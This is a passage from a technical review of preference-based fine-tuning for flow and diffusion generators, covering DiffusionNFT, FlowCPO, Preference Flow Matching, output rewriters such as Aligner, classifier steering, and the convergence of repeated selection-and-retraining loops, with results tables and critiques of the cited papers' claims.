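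Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DiffusionART* that DiffusionNFT training collapsed without the EMA, even with both good and bad images in the loss. The EMA is a slow copy of the network that both generates the new images and serves as $v_{\text{old}}$ in the loss. When they kept the slow copy for generating images but replaced it with the current network in the loss, training still collapsed. When they dropped the EMA and made two updates per batch, so that the second update pulled the network back toward where it had been before the first, training didn't collapse during the run but was 15 times slower. The pull toward an older version of the network seems to keep training stable.

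They also explain why training on good images alone led to collapse. If a language model trains on an unselected sample of its own text, the average update is zero, because the model already matches its samples. This isn't quite true of a flow model. If you add noise to the images it generates and compute the average velocity at each point, the result generally differs from the velocity the network used to generate them. If $e$ is this difference and $q$ is the average goodness of the images that could have led to a given noisy point, then the update on good images contains an unwanted term $qe$ and the update on bad images contains $-(1-q)e$, both unrelated to reward.

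Together they leave $(2q-1)e$, which is zero only where $q = \tfrac12$. Normalising the rewards makes $q$ average one half for each prompt, but not at every point. At low noise levels, whether the image is good is already clear from the point, so $q$ is often far from one half and much of the unwanted term remains. The EMA then has to limit this term, and how slow the EMA should be depends on the task. DiffusionNFT's default schedule was unstable when the task was to render text in images. Wan and colleagues had an interest in finding these faults because they propose a competing method, which computes one direction of improvement per prompt and needs no EMA. However, their ablations test the explanation directly.

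### FlowCPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Han and colleagues compared FlowCPO with positive-only fine-tuning and FlowDPO on the same image generator that Zheng and colleagues used. To build the pairs, the frozen reference model made 16 images for each prompt, and an automatic scorer picked the best as the winner and the worst as the loser. They built separate pairs and trained a separate model for each of three goals: GenEval, legible text measured by optical character recognition (OCR), and general appeal measured by the average of three scorers. Each prompt set contained about 20,000 to 50,000 prompts.

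Another experiment used a public dataset of about 10,000 image pairs labelled by volunteers. The images came from other generators, including FLUX.1-Dev and the larger version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Here a single model had to do well on everything.

The table shows results at a guidance scale of 3.0. PickScore and ImageReward are networks that predict how much people will like an image.

| Training | Pairs from | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | ImageReward |
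|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.59 | 0.47 | 22.28 | 0.71 |
| Positive-only | Reference model | 0.74 | 0.70 | 22.60 | 1.06 |
| FlowDPO | Reference model | 0.81 | 0.74 | 22.76 | 1.04 |
| FlowCPO, $b = 0.5$ | Reference model | 0.84 | 0.87 | 22.94 | 1.25 |
| Positive-only | Other models | 0.67 | 0.53 | 22.64 | 1.05 |
| FlowDPO | Other models | 0.61 | 0.48 | 22.54 | 0.91 |
| FlowCPO, $b = 0.5$ | Other models | 0.69 | 0.49 | 22.32 | 1.00 |
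| FlowCPO, $b = 1$ | Other models | 0.70 | 0.56 | 22.46 | 1.02 |

Learning from the dispreferred outputs clearly helped when the pairs came from the reference model. The gap between methods was largest without guidance, where FlowCPO scored 0.76 on GenEval and the other two methods scored 0.59, compared with 0.24 for the untrained model. Part of the gain without guidance is probably unrelated to preferences, because Han and colleagues generated the training images with a guidance scale of 4.5, and any method that imitates those images also learns some of the effect of guidance.

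The training loop used no reward model, but scorers had chosen every winner and loser in these pairs. For GenEval and OCR, the same measure selected the training data and evaluated the result, so exploiting a flaw in the scorer would look like an improvement. The general-appeal model provides a better test because ImageReward, unlike PickScore, wasn't used to select its training data. FlowCPO led on ImageReward by a wide margin. However, all these measures are automatic and may miss the same problems.

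Specialisation also affected scores on GenEval. The FlowDPO model trained for general appeal scored 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the untrained model. The FlowCPO model with the same goal scored 0.65, and the positive-only model scored 0.69.

FlowCPO also made images for the same prompt more alike. Han and colleagues generated eight images per prompt and computed the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct images among them. Without guidance, the score was 2.16 for the untrained model, 1.82 for the positive-only GenEval model and 1.74 for the FlowCPO one. But guidance reduces variety much more. The positive-only model needed a guidance scale of 4.5 to reach a GenEval score of 0.75, which left it with a Vendi score of only 1.45. FlowCPO therefore gave more variety for the same GenEval performance.

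With pairs from other models, FlowCPO was still the best on GenEval, but positive-only fine-tuning scored higher on PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2.1, another preference scorer. This is probably because both images in such a pair come from generators that are often better than the one being trained. Positive-only fine-tuning copies the qualities those generators share, while FlowCPO largely cancels them out by moving toward the winner and away from the loser.

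The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the datasets differed in more than their source. There were fewer pairs from other models, people had labelled them, and the two images in each pair were probably closer in quality than the best and worst of 16.

### How strongly to use the losers

Han and colleagues also varied the weight $\lambda$ in models trained only for GenEval. In their notation, a negative weight means subtraction and a positive one means mirrored fields. These are the results at a guidance scale of 3.0.

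| Losers | $\lambda$ | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0 | 0.72 | 22.50 | 1.03 |
| Subtracted | −0.1 | 0.77 | 22.48 | 1.07 |
| Subtracted | −1 | 0.70 | 21.39 | −0.28 |
| Mirrored, $b = 1$ | 0.1 | 0.77 | 22.47 | 1.06 |
| Mirrored, $b = 1$ | 1 | 0.78 | 21.69 | 0.76 |
| Mirrored, $b = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.84 | 22.20 | 1.01 |
| Either | ±10 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |

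At a weight of 0.1, subtraction and mirroring gave almost identical results. That fits the theorem above, since the two methods start with the same gradient and differ only through the pull toward $v_{\text{old}}$. The difference mattered at a weight of 1, where subtraction did worse on every measure than at 0.1. Without guidance, its GenEval score fell to 0.25, about the same as the untrained model's. Mirroring with $b = 0.5$ gave the best GenEval score overall, though it lowered PickScore compared with ignoring the dispreferred outputs. Neither method worked at a weight of 10.

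A developer with pairs from the model's own outputs can therefore start with mirrored fields, a weight of 1, $b$ between 0.5 and 1, and a slow EMA. If the training code supports only subtraction, a weight of about 0.1 is much safer. In both cases, the developer should also train a model with a weight of zero for comparison and track several measures that weren't used to choose the pairs, because the selected measure can keep improving while others get worse. Saving checkpoints often also helps. Han and colleagues reported the best checkpoint on validation data within 2,000 steps, so their scores don't show the effects of longer training.

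If the pairs come from other models, the developer should compare the losers with what the model currently produces. If the losers are better, as they may well be when a stronger model made them, moving away from them could undo some of the benefit of imitating the winners. The safer choice is then positive-only fine-tuning or FlowCPO with $b = 1$, which did better than $b = 0.5$ on most measures in that setting. Once the model has caught up, the developer can collect new pairs from its own outputs and train on the losers as well. These settings come from a single image generator and may need adjusting for others.

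## Transporting dispreferred outputs toward preferred ones

Developers who use a generator through an online service, as with GPT-4, usually have little or no access to its weights. They can still collect its outputs, ask people to compare them, and train a second model to turn the kind of output people reject into the kind they prefer. The second model then edits the generator's outputs, while the generator itself stays unchanged.

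*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* introduces Preference Flow Matching, which uses a flow that starts from dispreferred outputs instead of noise and moves them toward preferred ones. The method needs no scores and no Bradley–Terry assumption, because it uses preference judgements only to sort outputs into these two groups.

### Training the flow and using it

The second model is a velocity network $v$ that receives a position, a time and the prompt $x$. Its training is the flow matching regression described earlier, with the loser of each preference pair as the starting point and the winner as the target:

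$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(y_t, t \mid x) - (y_w - y_l)\big\|^2$$

The position $y_t$ is a random point on the straight line from the loser to the winner, plus a little Gaussian noise.

For a new prompt, the frozen reference model generates an output, and the flow carries it from time 0 to time 1. Nobody has to judge the new output. The velocity network can be much smaller than the reference model. In the paper's text experiment, it had 1.5 million parameters, compared with 124 million for the language model.

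### The flow reproduces the winners, not the pairs

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the velocity field as pointing from the rejected sample toward the preferred one. This is true of each pair's training target, but the trained field averages the velocities where lines from different pairs cross.

Suppose outputs are single numbers. In half of the pairs the loser is at 0 and the winner at 2, and in the other half the positions are reversed. The straight lines from loser to winner cross at 1 halfway through, where the average velocity is 0. Points that start at 0 and 2 move toward 1, slow down, and then return to about where they started. They can't pass each other because the velocity depends only on position and time, so if they met, they would stay together from then on.

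The endpoints have exactly the right distribution, since half of the winners are at 0 and half are at 2, but no point has moved from a loser to the winner it was paired with. If a prompt had many pairs, the developer could randomly reassign its winners to its losers and, with unlimited data, the flow would still turn the loser distribution into the winner distribution.

How much this matters depends on where the pairs come from. If each winner is a small correction of its loser, few of the lines joining losers to winners cross, and the flow mostly follows the pairs. In an ordinary preference dataset, the two outputs are separate samples, so the flow doesn't have to preserve details of the loser such as its setting. For example, the loser might be a blurred photograph of a dog on a beach and the winner a sharp one of a dog indoors.

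Some pairings persist through training, and a developer can choose one on purpose. *Reward Transport* (2026) generates molecules from noise and pairs the two in sorted order, so noise with a higher value on a chosen scale goes with molecules that have more of a chosen property. Choosing the noise then controls the property across groups of generated molecules. The same approach failed on three-dimensional structures. According to the paper's analysis, a pairing can carry information only if the network's best possible prediction depends on it.

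### Starting from outputs that have already won

Preference Flow Matching trains on paths that start at losers, but in use the starting points come from the reference model. If that model also wrote both outputs in every pair, its distribution is half winners and half losers, as shown earlier. Write $f$ for the complete journey from time 0 to time 1, and $f(p)$ for the distribution that results when the starting points follow $p$. A perfectly trained flow satisfies $f(p_l) = p_w$, so the final outputs follow

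$$f(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12 f(p_l) + \tfrac12 f(p_w) = \tfrac12\,p_w + \tfrac12 f(p_w).$$

Half of the outputs follow the winner distribution. The other half started as winners, and the flow has pushed them once more.

*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* claims in its appendix that outputs still follow the winner distribution $p_w$ after a second pass through the flow, as long as every output has some chance of losing. That condition ensures only that the flow had some training data at each starting point. Because a flow can be run backward, it can't map two different distributions to the same one. The first pass maps the loser distribution to $p_w$, so if the second pass also produced $p_w$, the winners and losers would have had the same distribution from the start.

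The extra push can help. Suppose that outputs differ only in their rank $u$, the share of the reference model's outputs that are worse, and that annotators never err. The share of losers below rank $u$ is $1-(1-u)^2$, and the share of winners below rank $u$ is $u^2$. Points on a line can't pass each other, so the flow has to send each percentile of the losers to the same percentile of the winners:

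$$f(u) = \sqrt{1-(1-u)^2}$$

An ideal flow moves an output of median quality from rank 0.50 to rank 0.87. The average final rank across the reference model's outputs is $\pi/4 \approx 0.79$, compared with 0.67 for the winner distribution. The average rank is also the win rate against a fresh reference sample, so one pass of the flow does nearly as well as the best of four samples, which wins 80% of the time.

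With real images or actions, the second push is riskier. In the example, the top tenth of ranks contains 10% of the reference model's outputs but only 1% of the losers, so in use the network has to move many starting points from a region where it saw few in training. In a space with many dimensions, there is also no particular reason why it would move a winner somewhere better. A developer who wants the winner distribution itself can train the flow to move both outputs of each pair to winners for the same prompt. The starting points then have the same distribution in training and in use. In the rank example, the average would be 0.67, without the bonus.

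The paper tests the mismatch on walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The flow raised the average score over three datasets from 56.8 to 60.9 when it started from the reference model's actions, and it reached 63.9 when it started from true dispreferred actions. Nearly all of the difference came from one dataset, where the scores were 72.6 and 80.6 respectively. The five runs from the reference model had a standard deviation of 15.8 on that dataset, so this is weak evidence that the mismatch does harm.

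Starting from true losers isn't practical anyway. To find them, the experimenters sampled two action sequences at a time and used the simulator's own reward to pick the worse one. Anyone who can do that can use the better one instead, which scored 62.4. Moving the worse sequence did slightly better than that, although this difference too is small compared with the variation between runs.

### Results on points, digits and film reviews

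The simplest experiment in *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* is in two dimensions. The true reward has eight peaks, and the reference model covers only part of the area they occupy. A reward model fitted to the comparisons was wrong in regions without samples, and the model trained with RLHF drifted into those regions. DPO also failed to match the preferences. The flow reproduced the preferred points, as expected, because the winner distribution contains nothing that the reference model couldn't produce. RLHF and DPO were both run with $\beta = 1$, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with a stronger penalty.

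The image experiment used MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. The prompt was a digit, and the reference model was a GAN, an older kind of image generator. A classifier scored how closely each image matched the requested digit, and the image with the higher score was treated as preferred. The average score was 0.839 for the reference model and 0.984 after one pass through the flow. RLHF reached 0.917 and DPO 0.894, but DPO with a small $\beta$ fell to 0.540. A GAN doesn't provide the likelihoods that DPO compares, so the DPO baseline must have used an approximation and may not show DPO at its best.

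The reported averages for the training pairs, 0.395 for losers and 0.998 for winners, are also puzzling. If the pairs were plain samples from the reference model, the mean of these two numbers would be 0.839, but it is 0.70. Either the figures come from a small number of images, or the dataset excludes pairs with two good images.

For text, the task was to make film reviews more positive. Each training pair consisted of two real IMDB reviews chosen at random, and a sentiment classifier labelled the more positive one as the winner. The reference model was GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on such reviews. The table gives the classifier's average score for 100 generated reviews before and after the flow edited them.

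| Generator | No flow | One pass | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.36 | 0.64 | 2.75 |
| Model trained with PPO | 2.02 | 2.18 | 2.79 |

One pass improved the reference model's reviews, but GPT-4 preferred them to the PPO model's reviews only 2% of the time. After five passes, the rate rose to 85%.

Both judges measured only sentiment. The classifier had also labelled the training pairs, and GPT-4 was told only to choose the review with "a more positive sentiment". A review could therefore become repetitive, or turn into a review of another film, without scoring lower. PPO limits such drift by penalising departures from the reference model, but nothing limits it when the flow is applied repeatedly. The win rates also exaggerate small changes. One pass of the flow after PPO raised the average score by only 0.16, yet the edited reviews won 99% of the time, perhaps because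 GPT-4 compared each one with its unedited version.

All five passes used the same flow, without new comparisons between them. The paper's convergence theorem for repeated rounds doesn't cover this, because it assumes new pairs from the latest distribution in every round. In the rank example, applying one ideal flow three times moves a median output to ranks 0.87, 0.991 and 0.99996, so almost all outputs soon cluster at the very top. With each pass, a real flow receives outputs that look less like the losers it was trained on. Its good score after five passes shows that the learned direction toward positive language still worked after that many passes, though this task may need only one direction.

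### Results on simulated robots

The control experiments are more informative because the simulator measures how well the robot moves. They used four simulated robots from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot behaviour, with three datasets for each robot, taken from random, mediocre and expert controllers. The reference model learned by imitating the recorded actions, a method called behaviour cloning. It then generated 1,000 pairs of ten-step action sequences per dataset. Both sequences in a pair started from the same situation, and a program labelled the one with the higher true reward as the winner.

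The averages below come from the results table in *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching*. On this scale, 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Datasets | Reference model | DPO | Preference Flow Matching | Imitating winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.62 | 9.60 | 10.84 | 8.79 |
| Medium | 61.08 | 66.13 | 67.89 | 61.05 |
| Expert | 109.19 | 111.75 | 110.58 | 38.06 |
| All twelve | 59.97 | 62.49 | 63.10 | 35.97 |

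The flow and DPO score almost the same. The flow's lead of 0.61 points comes entirely from hopper, a one-legged robot. Without it, DPO would average 64.6 and the flow 64.3. Coming this close to DPO is still respectable for a method that does not change the reference model, especially since the experimenters tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100 for DPO and reported the best result.

The last column reports a separate behaviour cloning model that the experimenters trained on the 1,000 winning sequences, apparently from scratch. It learned from about 10,000 steps and didn't build on the reference model, which had learned from the whole dataset. Its much worse results therefore don't show how well positive-only fine-tuning works.

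The choice of target doesn't explain the failure on expert data either, because the flow used the same winners and scored 110.58. The baseline probably failed because an expert's recordings show almost nothing except smooth running. A model trained on a few of them has no examples of recovering from a stumble, so each small mistake leads it further from the situations in its training data. On halfcheetah, a running robot, the baseline scored 4.77 on expert data, while the reference model scored 91.02. The baseline roughly matched the reference model on the random and medium datasets, and it had the best score on two of the twelve datasets. The paper doesn't include a fair test of transport against imitation, which would fine-tune the reference model itself on the winning sequences.

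The flow itself gained little on expert data. The paper attributes this to near-perfect outputs almost never appearing among the dispreferred outputs, so that the flow starts from unfamiliar points. This can hold for individual outputs but not for most, because half of the reference model's samples follow the distribution of dispreferred outputs, however good the model is. A simpler explanation is that there was little room left for improvement.

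### Showing the network what it is supposed to improve

If the network received each path's starting point, it could tell the path from 0 to 2 apart from the path from 2 to 0 where they cross, and predict 2 for the first and −2 for the second. *Counterfactual Transport Flows for Offline Conservative Trajectory Refinement* (Krieger, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for recorded robot behaviour, giving the network the starting point at every step. A developer can also stop partway along the path, at any fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, to make a smaller change.

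Knowing the starting point creates a new problem when it has several possible targets. Suppose losers at 0 are paired equally often with winners at 2 and winners at 4. A flow without randomness can take 0 to only one endpoint, so it ends up at the average, 3, where there may be no good output. Krieger and colleagues reduce this risk by pairing each recording with a similar one that earned a higher return. They compress each recording into a list of numbers, then search its three nearest neighbours for a better one.

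Training on nearby pairs was essential. On a maze task, flows trained this way raised the predicted return by 69, while flows trained on better recordings from anywhere in the dataset lowered it by 11. On running tasks, the changes were +1,180 and −211. Replacing each recording with a random better one raised the predicted return more, by 118 on the maze task and 1,820 on the running tasks, but kept much less of the original behaviour.

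Krieger and colleagues estimated these gains with a network they trained to predict returns. They didn't run the revised behaviour in the simulator, so some of it may be physically impossible, and they list guaranteeing feasibility as an open problem.

*Flow to Better*, which came out shortly before Preference Flow Matching, avoids the averaging in another way. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Flow to Better*, trained a diffusion model that starts from random noise and looks at the worse recording while it generates a better one. Different noise can lead to different improvements, so a loser at 0 could become 2 on one attempt and 4 on the next. The procedure has four steps:

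1. Fit a Bradley–Terry scorer to a few comparisons of complete recordings.
2. Score all the unlabelled recordings and sort them into blocks from worst to best.
3. Train the diffusion model to turn a recording from one block into one from the next block up.
4. Run the best recordings through the model several times, then train a controller to imitate the results.

The method therefore uses a reward model, but this model scores complete recordings instead of single actions. With only 15 comparisons, its scores on one hopper dataset had a correlation of 0.99 with the true returns. The controller learns from the generator's output and then acts without the generator.

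Controllers trained this way averaged 85.5 on six D4RL datasets. The best other method that learned from comparisons averaged 79.5, and an ordinary method with access to the true rewards averaged 90.3. On five robot-arm tasks, the controllers succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 37% for the best other method. Both sets of results come from running the controllers in the simulator. Zhang and colleagues also checked the generated recordings against the simulator's physics and found that the errors stayed small.

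The process mostly brought ordinary behaviour up to the level of the best. On one hopper dataset, the average return of the selected recordings rose from 1,441 to 3,079, but the highest return rose only from 3,189 to 3,295. Zhang and colleagues also added the generated recordings to the data for standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The average score of one algorithm rose from 82.8 to 87.5 and that of another from 89.7 to 90.2. For the second algorithm, synthetic data that merely resembled the original recordings worked just as well. Training took one to two days on a single graphics card, and the computation required rises steeply with the length of the recordings.

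### Rewriting text

A flow requires every output to be a list of numbers of the same length, with meaningful directions between them. Text has neither property, since reviews vary in length and there is no sentence halfway between "I loved it" and "The plot made no sense". The IMDB experiment therefore used an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress text into 1,024 numbers and turn those numbers back into text. The flow moved points in this compressed space.

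This makes the quality of the output depend on the autoencoder. A long answer has to fit into the same 1,024 numbers as a short one, so details are lost. Even if the flow moved nothing, the decoder could change a name or a figure, because it generates the text again from those numbers. The flow may also end in a region where the decoder was never trained on real text. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* names long texts as a problem for future work. The later transport methods described here mostly deal with actions or molecules.

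A language model can do the same job without the compression, because it can read one text and write another. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained such a rewriter. It receives the question $x$ and an original answer $y_o$, and learns to write a corrected answer $y_c$ by ordinary next-word prediction:

$$-\log \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)$$

In use, the generator $\pi$ writes an answer and the rewriter $\mu$ revises it. The chance that the combined system gives a particular corrected answer is a sum over all the originals that might have led to it:

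$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_{y} \mu(y_c \mid y, x)\,\pi(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)\,\pi(y_o \mid x)$$

Taking negative logarithms shows that the rewriter's loss plus a constant is an upper bound on the combined system's loss on the corrected answers. So training the rewriter is an indirect form of positive-only fine-tuning. But the bound is very loose for long answers, because any one original answer has a tiny probability.

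Ordinary preference pairs are poor training data for a rewriter. In the three-answer example, the reference model writes both outputs. When the best answer, A, is the loser, the winner is equally likely to be A (when both outputs are the same), B or C. A rewriter that learned the pairs perfectly would therefore replace the best answer with the wrong one a third of the time. Overall, its outputs would be 29% A, 33% B and 38% C, almost exactly the distribution of winners. Seeing the original would hardly help it, because the winner of such a pair depends little on the loser.

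Ji and colleagues collected answers to 27,000 questions from several open models and had GPT-4, Llama 2 and human annotators revise them according to written principles. Answers that already met the principles stayed the same, so the rewriting model also learned when to leave an answer unchanged. An initial warm-up phase, in which the model only copied answers, improved the final results.

One rewriter with 7 billion parameters worked with 11 different generators. On two sets of safety-related questions, it improved helpfulness by 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% on average, in comparisons with the original answers. The paper's abstract gives 68.9% for helpfulness, which matches the average for two other tests, on empathy and reasoning. The rewriter also improved GPT-4's answers, by 17.5% for helpfulness and 26.9% for harmlessness. But on one of the question sets, the answers of the largest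 Llama 2 model became 6.6% less helpful.

Some of the improvement to weaker generators probably comes from the stronger models that wrote the corrections. A comparison on the same data helps to separate this effect from the benefit of seeing the original answer. Alpaca-7B with the rewriter beat a copy of Alpaca-7B fine-tuned with supervised learning by 23.1% on helpfulness but only 0.4% on harmlessness, so seeing the original answer seems to improve helpfulness and hardly affect harmlessness. However, the combined system runs two models for every answer, while the fine-tuned copy runs only one. The rewriter also matched or beat RLHF and DPO on three existing preference datasets.

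The main drawback is the extra computation, since each answer has to be written twice. But training the rewriter doesn't take more computation as the generator grows. For a generator with 70 billion parameters, Ji and colleagues estimate that DPO would need about 11 times the training resources that the rewriter does, and RLHF about 22 times. An alternative that avoids training a rewriter is to ask the generator to criticise and revise its own answer. With GPT-4, this improved helpfulness by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% for the rewriter, but harmlessness by only 15.3%, compared with 26.9%.

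*Stream Aligner* (2025) applies the same idea one sentence at a time. Taking into account the text so far, it copies a sentence if it is good and rewrites it otherwise. An early mistake can therefore be corrected before it affects the rest of the answer. However, the generator and the rewriter have to take turns, which is less convenient than revising a finished answer.

Some methods with "transport" in their names change the generator's weights instead of editing its outputs afterward. *PLOT* (2026), for example, trains a language model with a loss based on optimal transport, which is the way of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The loss compares the model's distribution over tokens with a target distribution, which can come from a reward model or from the difference in word frequencies between preferred and dispreferred texts.

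### Steering the generator while it works

Image generators and many robot controllers build their outputs in small steps, so a developer can also intervene before the output is finished. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PC-Flow*, keep the generator frozen and train a small classifier that gives each partly finished image $x_t$ a preference score $S$ between 0 and 1. The gradient of $\log S$ shows which small change would raise the score most, and the method adds it to the generator's velocity:

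$$v_{\text{new}}(x_t, t) = v(x_t, t) + \gamma\,c(t)\,\nabla \log S(x_t)$$

Here $c(t)$ depends only on time, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The intended distribution is proportional to the generator's distribution times $S$. This is the tilted distribution with reward $\log S$ and $\beta = 1$. The classifier is therefore a kind of reward model, although Wang and colleagues train it with a version of the DPO loss, without a reference model.

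The method samples exactly from this target only if the score of an unfinished image equals the average score of the images that the generator might turn it into at the next step. Wang and colleagues define the probability of each steered step as its old probability times the ratio of the new score to the current one, and these probabilities add up to one only when this condition holds. Training doesn't enforce the condition, because the loss compares changes in score between winners and losers and can be low even when the condition fails.

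Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of images from older generators, using two graphics cards for 2,000 steps, and used it to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On one set of prompts, an automatic measure of aesthetic quality rose from 5.57 to 5.94, and PickScore from 22.53 to 22.63. When people chose among five generators, they picked the steered one 26.4% of the time and the unsteered one 12.3%. The best strength was $\gamma = 0.1$, and all four automatic measures were lower at 0.2.

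Wang and colleagues claim that the method achieves "DPO-level alignment" with much less training compute. Their tables compare it with the unsteered generator and three unrelated ones, but not with a copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with DPO. The results support the claim that steering improves this generator with little training compute, but they don't show how it compares with DPO.

*PreferenceFlow* (2026) steers robot controllers in much the same way, using a preference score learned from moments when a person stepped in to correct the robot. A score for a half-finished action means little, so the method extrapolates to the likely finished action and computes the gradient there. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee samples from the tilted distribution.

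Steering requires access to the generator's velocity at every step, so a developer who receives only finished images from an online service can't use it. Preference Flow Matching can edit those images without knowledge of how the service made them.

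## Repeating selection and retraining over several rounds

When annotators compare two candidates, one round of selection can at most double an output's probability. To increase it further, a developer can repeat the procedure, as RAFT does with a reward model. In each round, the latest model generates $K$ new candidates per prompt, a person or a scorer picks one, and the developer retrains the model on the picks.

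Ferbach and colleagues point out that the loop can also run without anyone planning it, because images that users pick, like those in JourneyDB, end up in the training data of later models.

In the three-answer example, the first round raised A's probability from 0.20 to 0.28. In the second round, A is compared with answers from the improved model, so its average win rate falls from 0.70 to 0.67, and its new probability is $2 \times 0.28 \times 0.67 \approx 0.38$. The table continues the calculation, with new verdicts in every round. The answers' weights, which are the exponentials of their rewards, are still 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C.

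| Round | A | B | C | Average weight | Variance of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 2.17 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 2.47 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 3.32 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 3.89 | 0.21 |

### Why the loop maximises a reward

Ferbach and colleagues assume that people choose among $K$ candidates with probabilities proportional to their weights, which is the Bradley–Terry model extended to more than two options. They also assume that each retrained model reproduces the selected outputs' distribution exactly. One round then multiplies each output's probability by

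$$H(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{r(y_i)}}\right],$$

where the other candidates $y_i$ come from the current model. The fraction inside the average is below $K$, so an output's probability can grow at most $K$-fold per round and $K^t$-fold in $t$ rounds. An answer that the reference model gives once in a million tries therefore needs about 20 rounds of pairwise selection to become common, or 10 rounds with four candidates. A real loop will probably lose such an answer before then, because it trains on a limited number of samples and the answer may never appear among them.

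For two candidates with weights $a$ and $b$, the average weight of the selected one is

$$\frac{a^2 + b^2}{a+b} = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{(a-b)^2}{2(a+b)}.$$

The second term is the gain from selection. With weights of 4 and 1, the average rises from 2.5 to 3.4. Averaging over all pairs turns $(a-b)^2$ into twice the variance, and $a+b$ is at most twice the highest weight, $e^{r_*}$. The same argument for $K$ candidates gives the theorem that Ferbach and colleagues prove:

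$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\big[e^{r}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

In the first round of the example, the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.16, and the actual gain is 0.27.

The average weight has to converge to the maximum. Ferbach and colleagues show that the share of outputs above any given reward never falls from one round to the next, so some outputs near the maximum always remain. While the average is well below the maximum, these outputs keep the variance above a fixed level, so the average rises by at least a fixed amount each round, which can't continue forever because the average can't exceed the maximum. The variance goes to zero once nearly all outputs have the top reward.

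If the starting model gives the best outputs positive probability, its distribution converges over repeated rounds to the starting distribution restricted to those outputs. The best outputs keep their original proportions because $H$ depends only on the reward, and all other outputs disappear, even those that are only slightly worse.

For large $K$, the factor $H$ approaches $e^{r(y)}$ divided by a constant. Over $t$ rounds, each starting probability is therefore multiplied by $e^{t\,r(y)}$, up to a constant, which gives the tilted distribution with $\beta = 1/t$. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that $t$ rounds of selection and retraining give the same result as RLHF at that $\beta$. In the example, two rounds with very many candidates would give 65%, 24% and 10%, and five rounds would bring A to 95%. With two candidates, reaching 95% takes ten rounds.

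Repeating the loop weakens the claim that imitation avoids reward maximisation. The choices follow some reward, and repeated rounds maximise it, including any part that comes from annotators' mistakes. This happens even though the training loss contains no reward or rejected outputs and, if people make the choices, nobody fits a reward model. The restraint described earlier applies only to a single round. For example, if annotators always prefer A, another answer is chosen only when neither candidate is A, so the combined share of the other answers is squared in every round. Starting at 80%, that share falls to 64%, 41%, 17%, 3% and 0.08% over five rounds, which leaves the model almost as extreme as the RLHF optimum that the single round avoided.

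### The convergence theorem for Preference Flow Matching

*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* also describes an iterated version of its method. After each round, annotators compare outputs from the latest distribution, and the developer trains a new flow on those pairs. The paper reports nearly perfect scores on handwritten digits after two rounds.

Under the paper's Theorem 4.2, repeated selection converges to a uniform distribution over the outputs with the highest average win rate against the reference model. The theorem assumes that the reference density and the preference probabilities are square-integrable (their squares have finite integrals). It also treats each round's outputs as exact samples from the winner distribution, although a flow that starts from the reference model's outputs pushes some of them further. The paper concludes that repetition removes the single-round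 restriction to $\beta = 1$ and reaches the RLHF optimum as $\beta \to 0$.

That conclusion is right under the Bradley–Terry model. However, the update multiplies the probabilities of equally good outputs by the same factor, so in the limit they keep the reference model's proportions rather than becoming uniform, as in Ferbach and colleagues' theorem.

The paper presents the method as free of the Bradley–Terry assumption, but without that assumption the limit may not exist. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, C always beats A, and the reference model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. C has the highest average win rate against the reference model, 60%, so the theorem predicts that C will take over. C's probability does rise to 70% by the sixth round. But once the model mostly writes C, B wins most of its comparisons. By the eighth round B leads with 58%, and the probabilities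 continue to cycle.

The gap in the proof is the claim that selection leaves a distribution unchanged only if all its outputs have the highest win rate. A model that always writes the same answer also stays unchanged, however bad the answer is, because annotators have nothing else to choose.

### What happened in experiments

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on two artificial datasets with a small diffusion model. In one, the points formed eight clusters, and the reward fell with distance from the centre of one cluster, except within a radius of 1, where it was constant to keep the model from collapsing to a single point. In the other, the points formed two crescents, and the reward was a classifier's probability that a point belonged to one of them. In each round, they generated 10,000 points and kept 5,000 through pairwise choices. After five rounds, nearly everything the model generated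 lay in the favoured cluster or crescent.

They then used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. A flow matching model trained on the real photographs generated 50,000 images per round, and selection kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model was generating almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds.

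In the next experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, a plausible stand-in for image clarity. The average reward rose steadily, but the class proportions became more and more unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. This result is more worrying than the previous one because the reward didn't specify a class.

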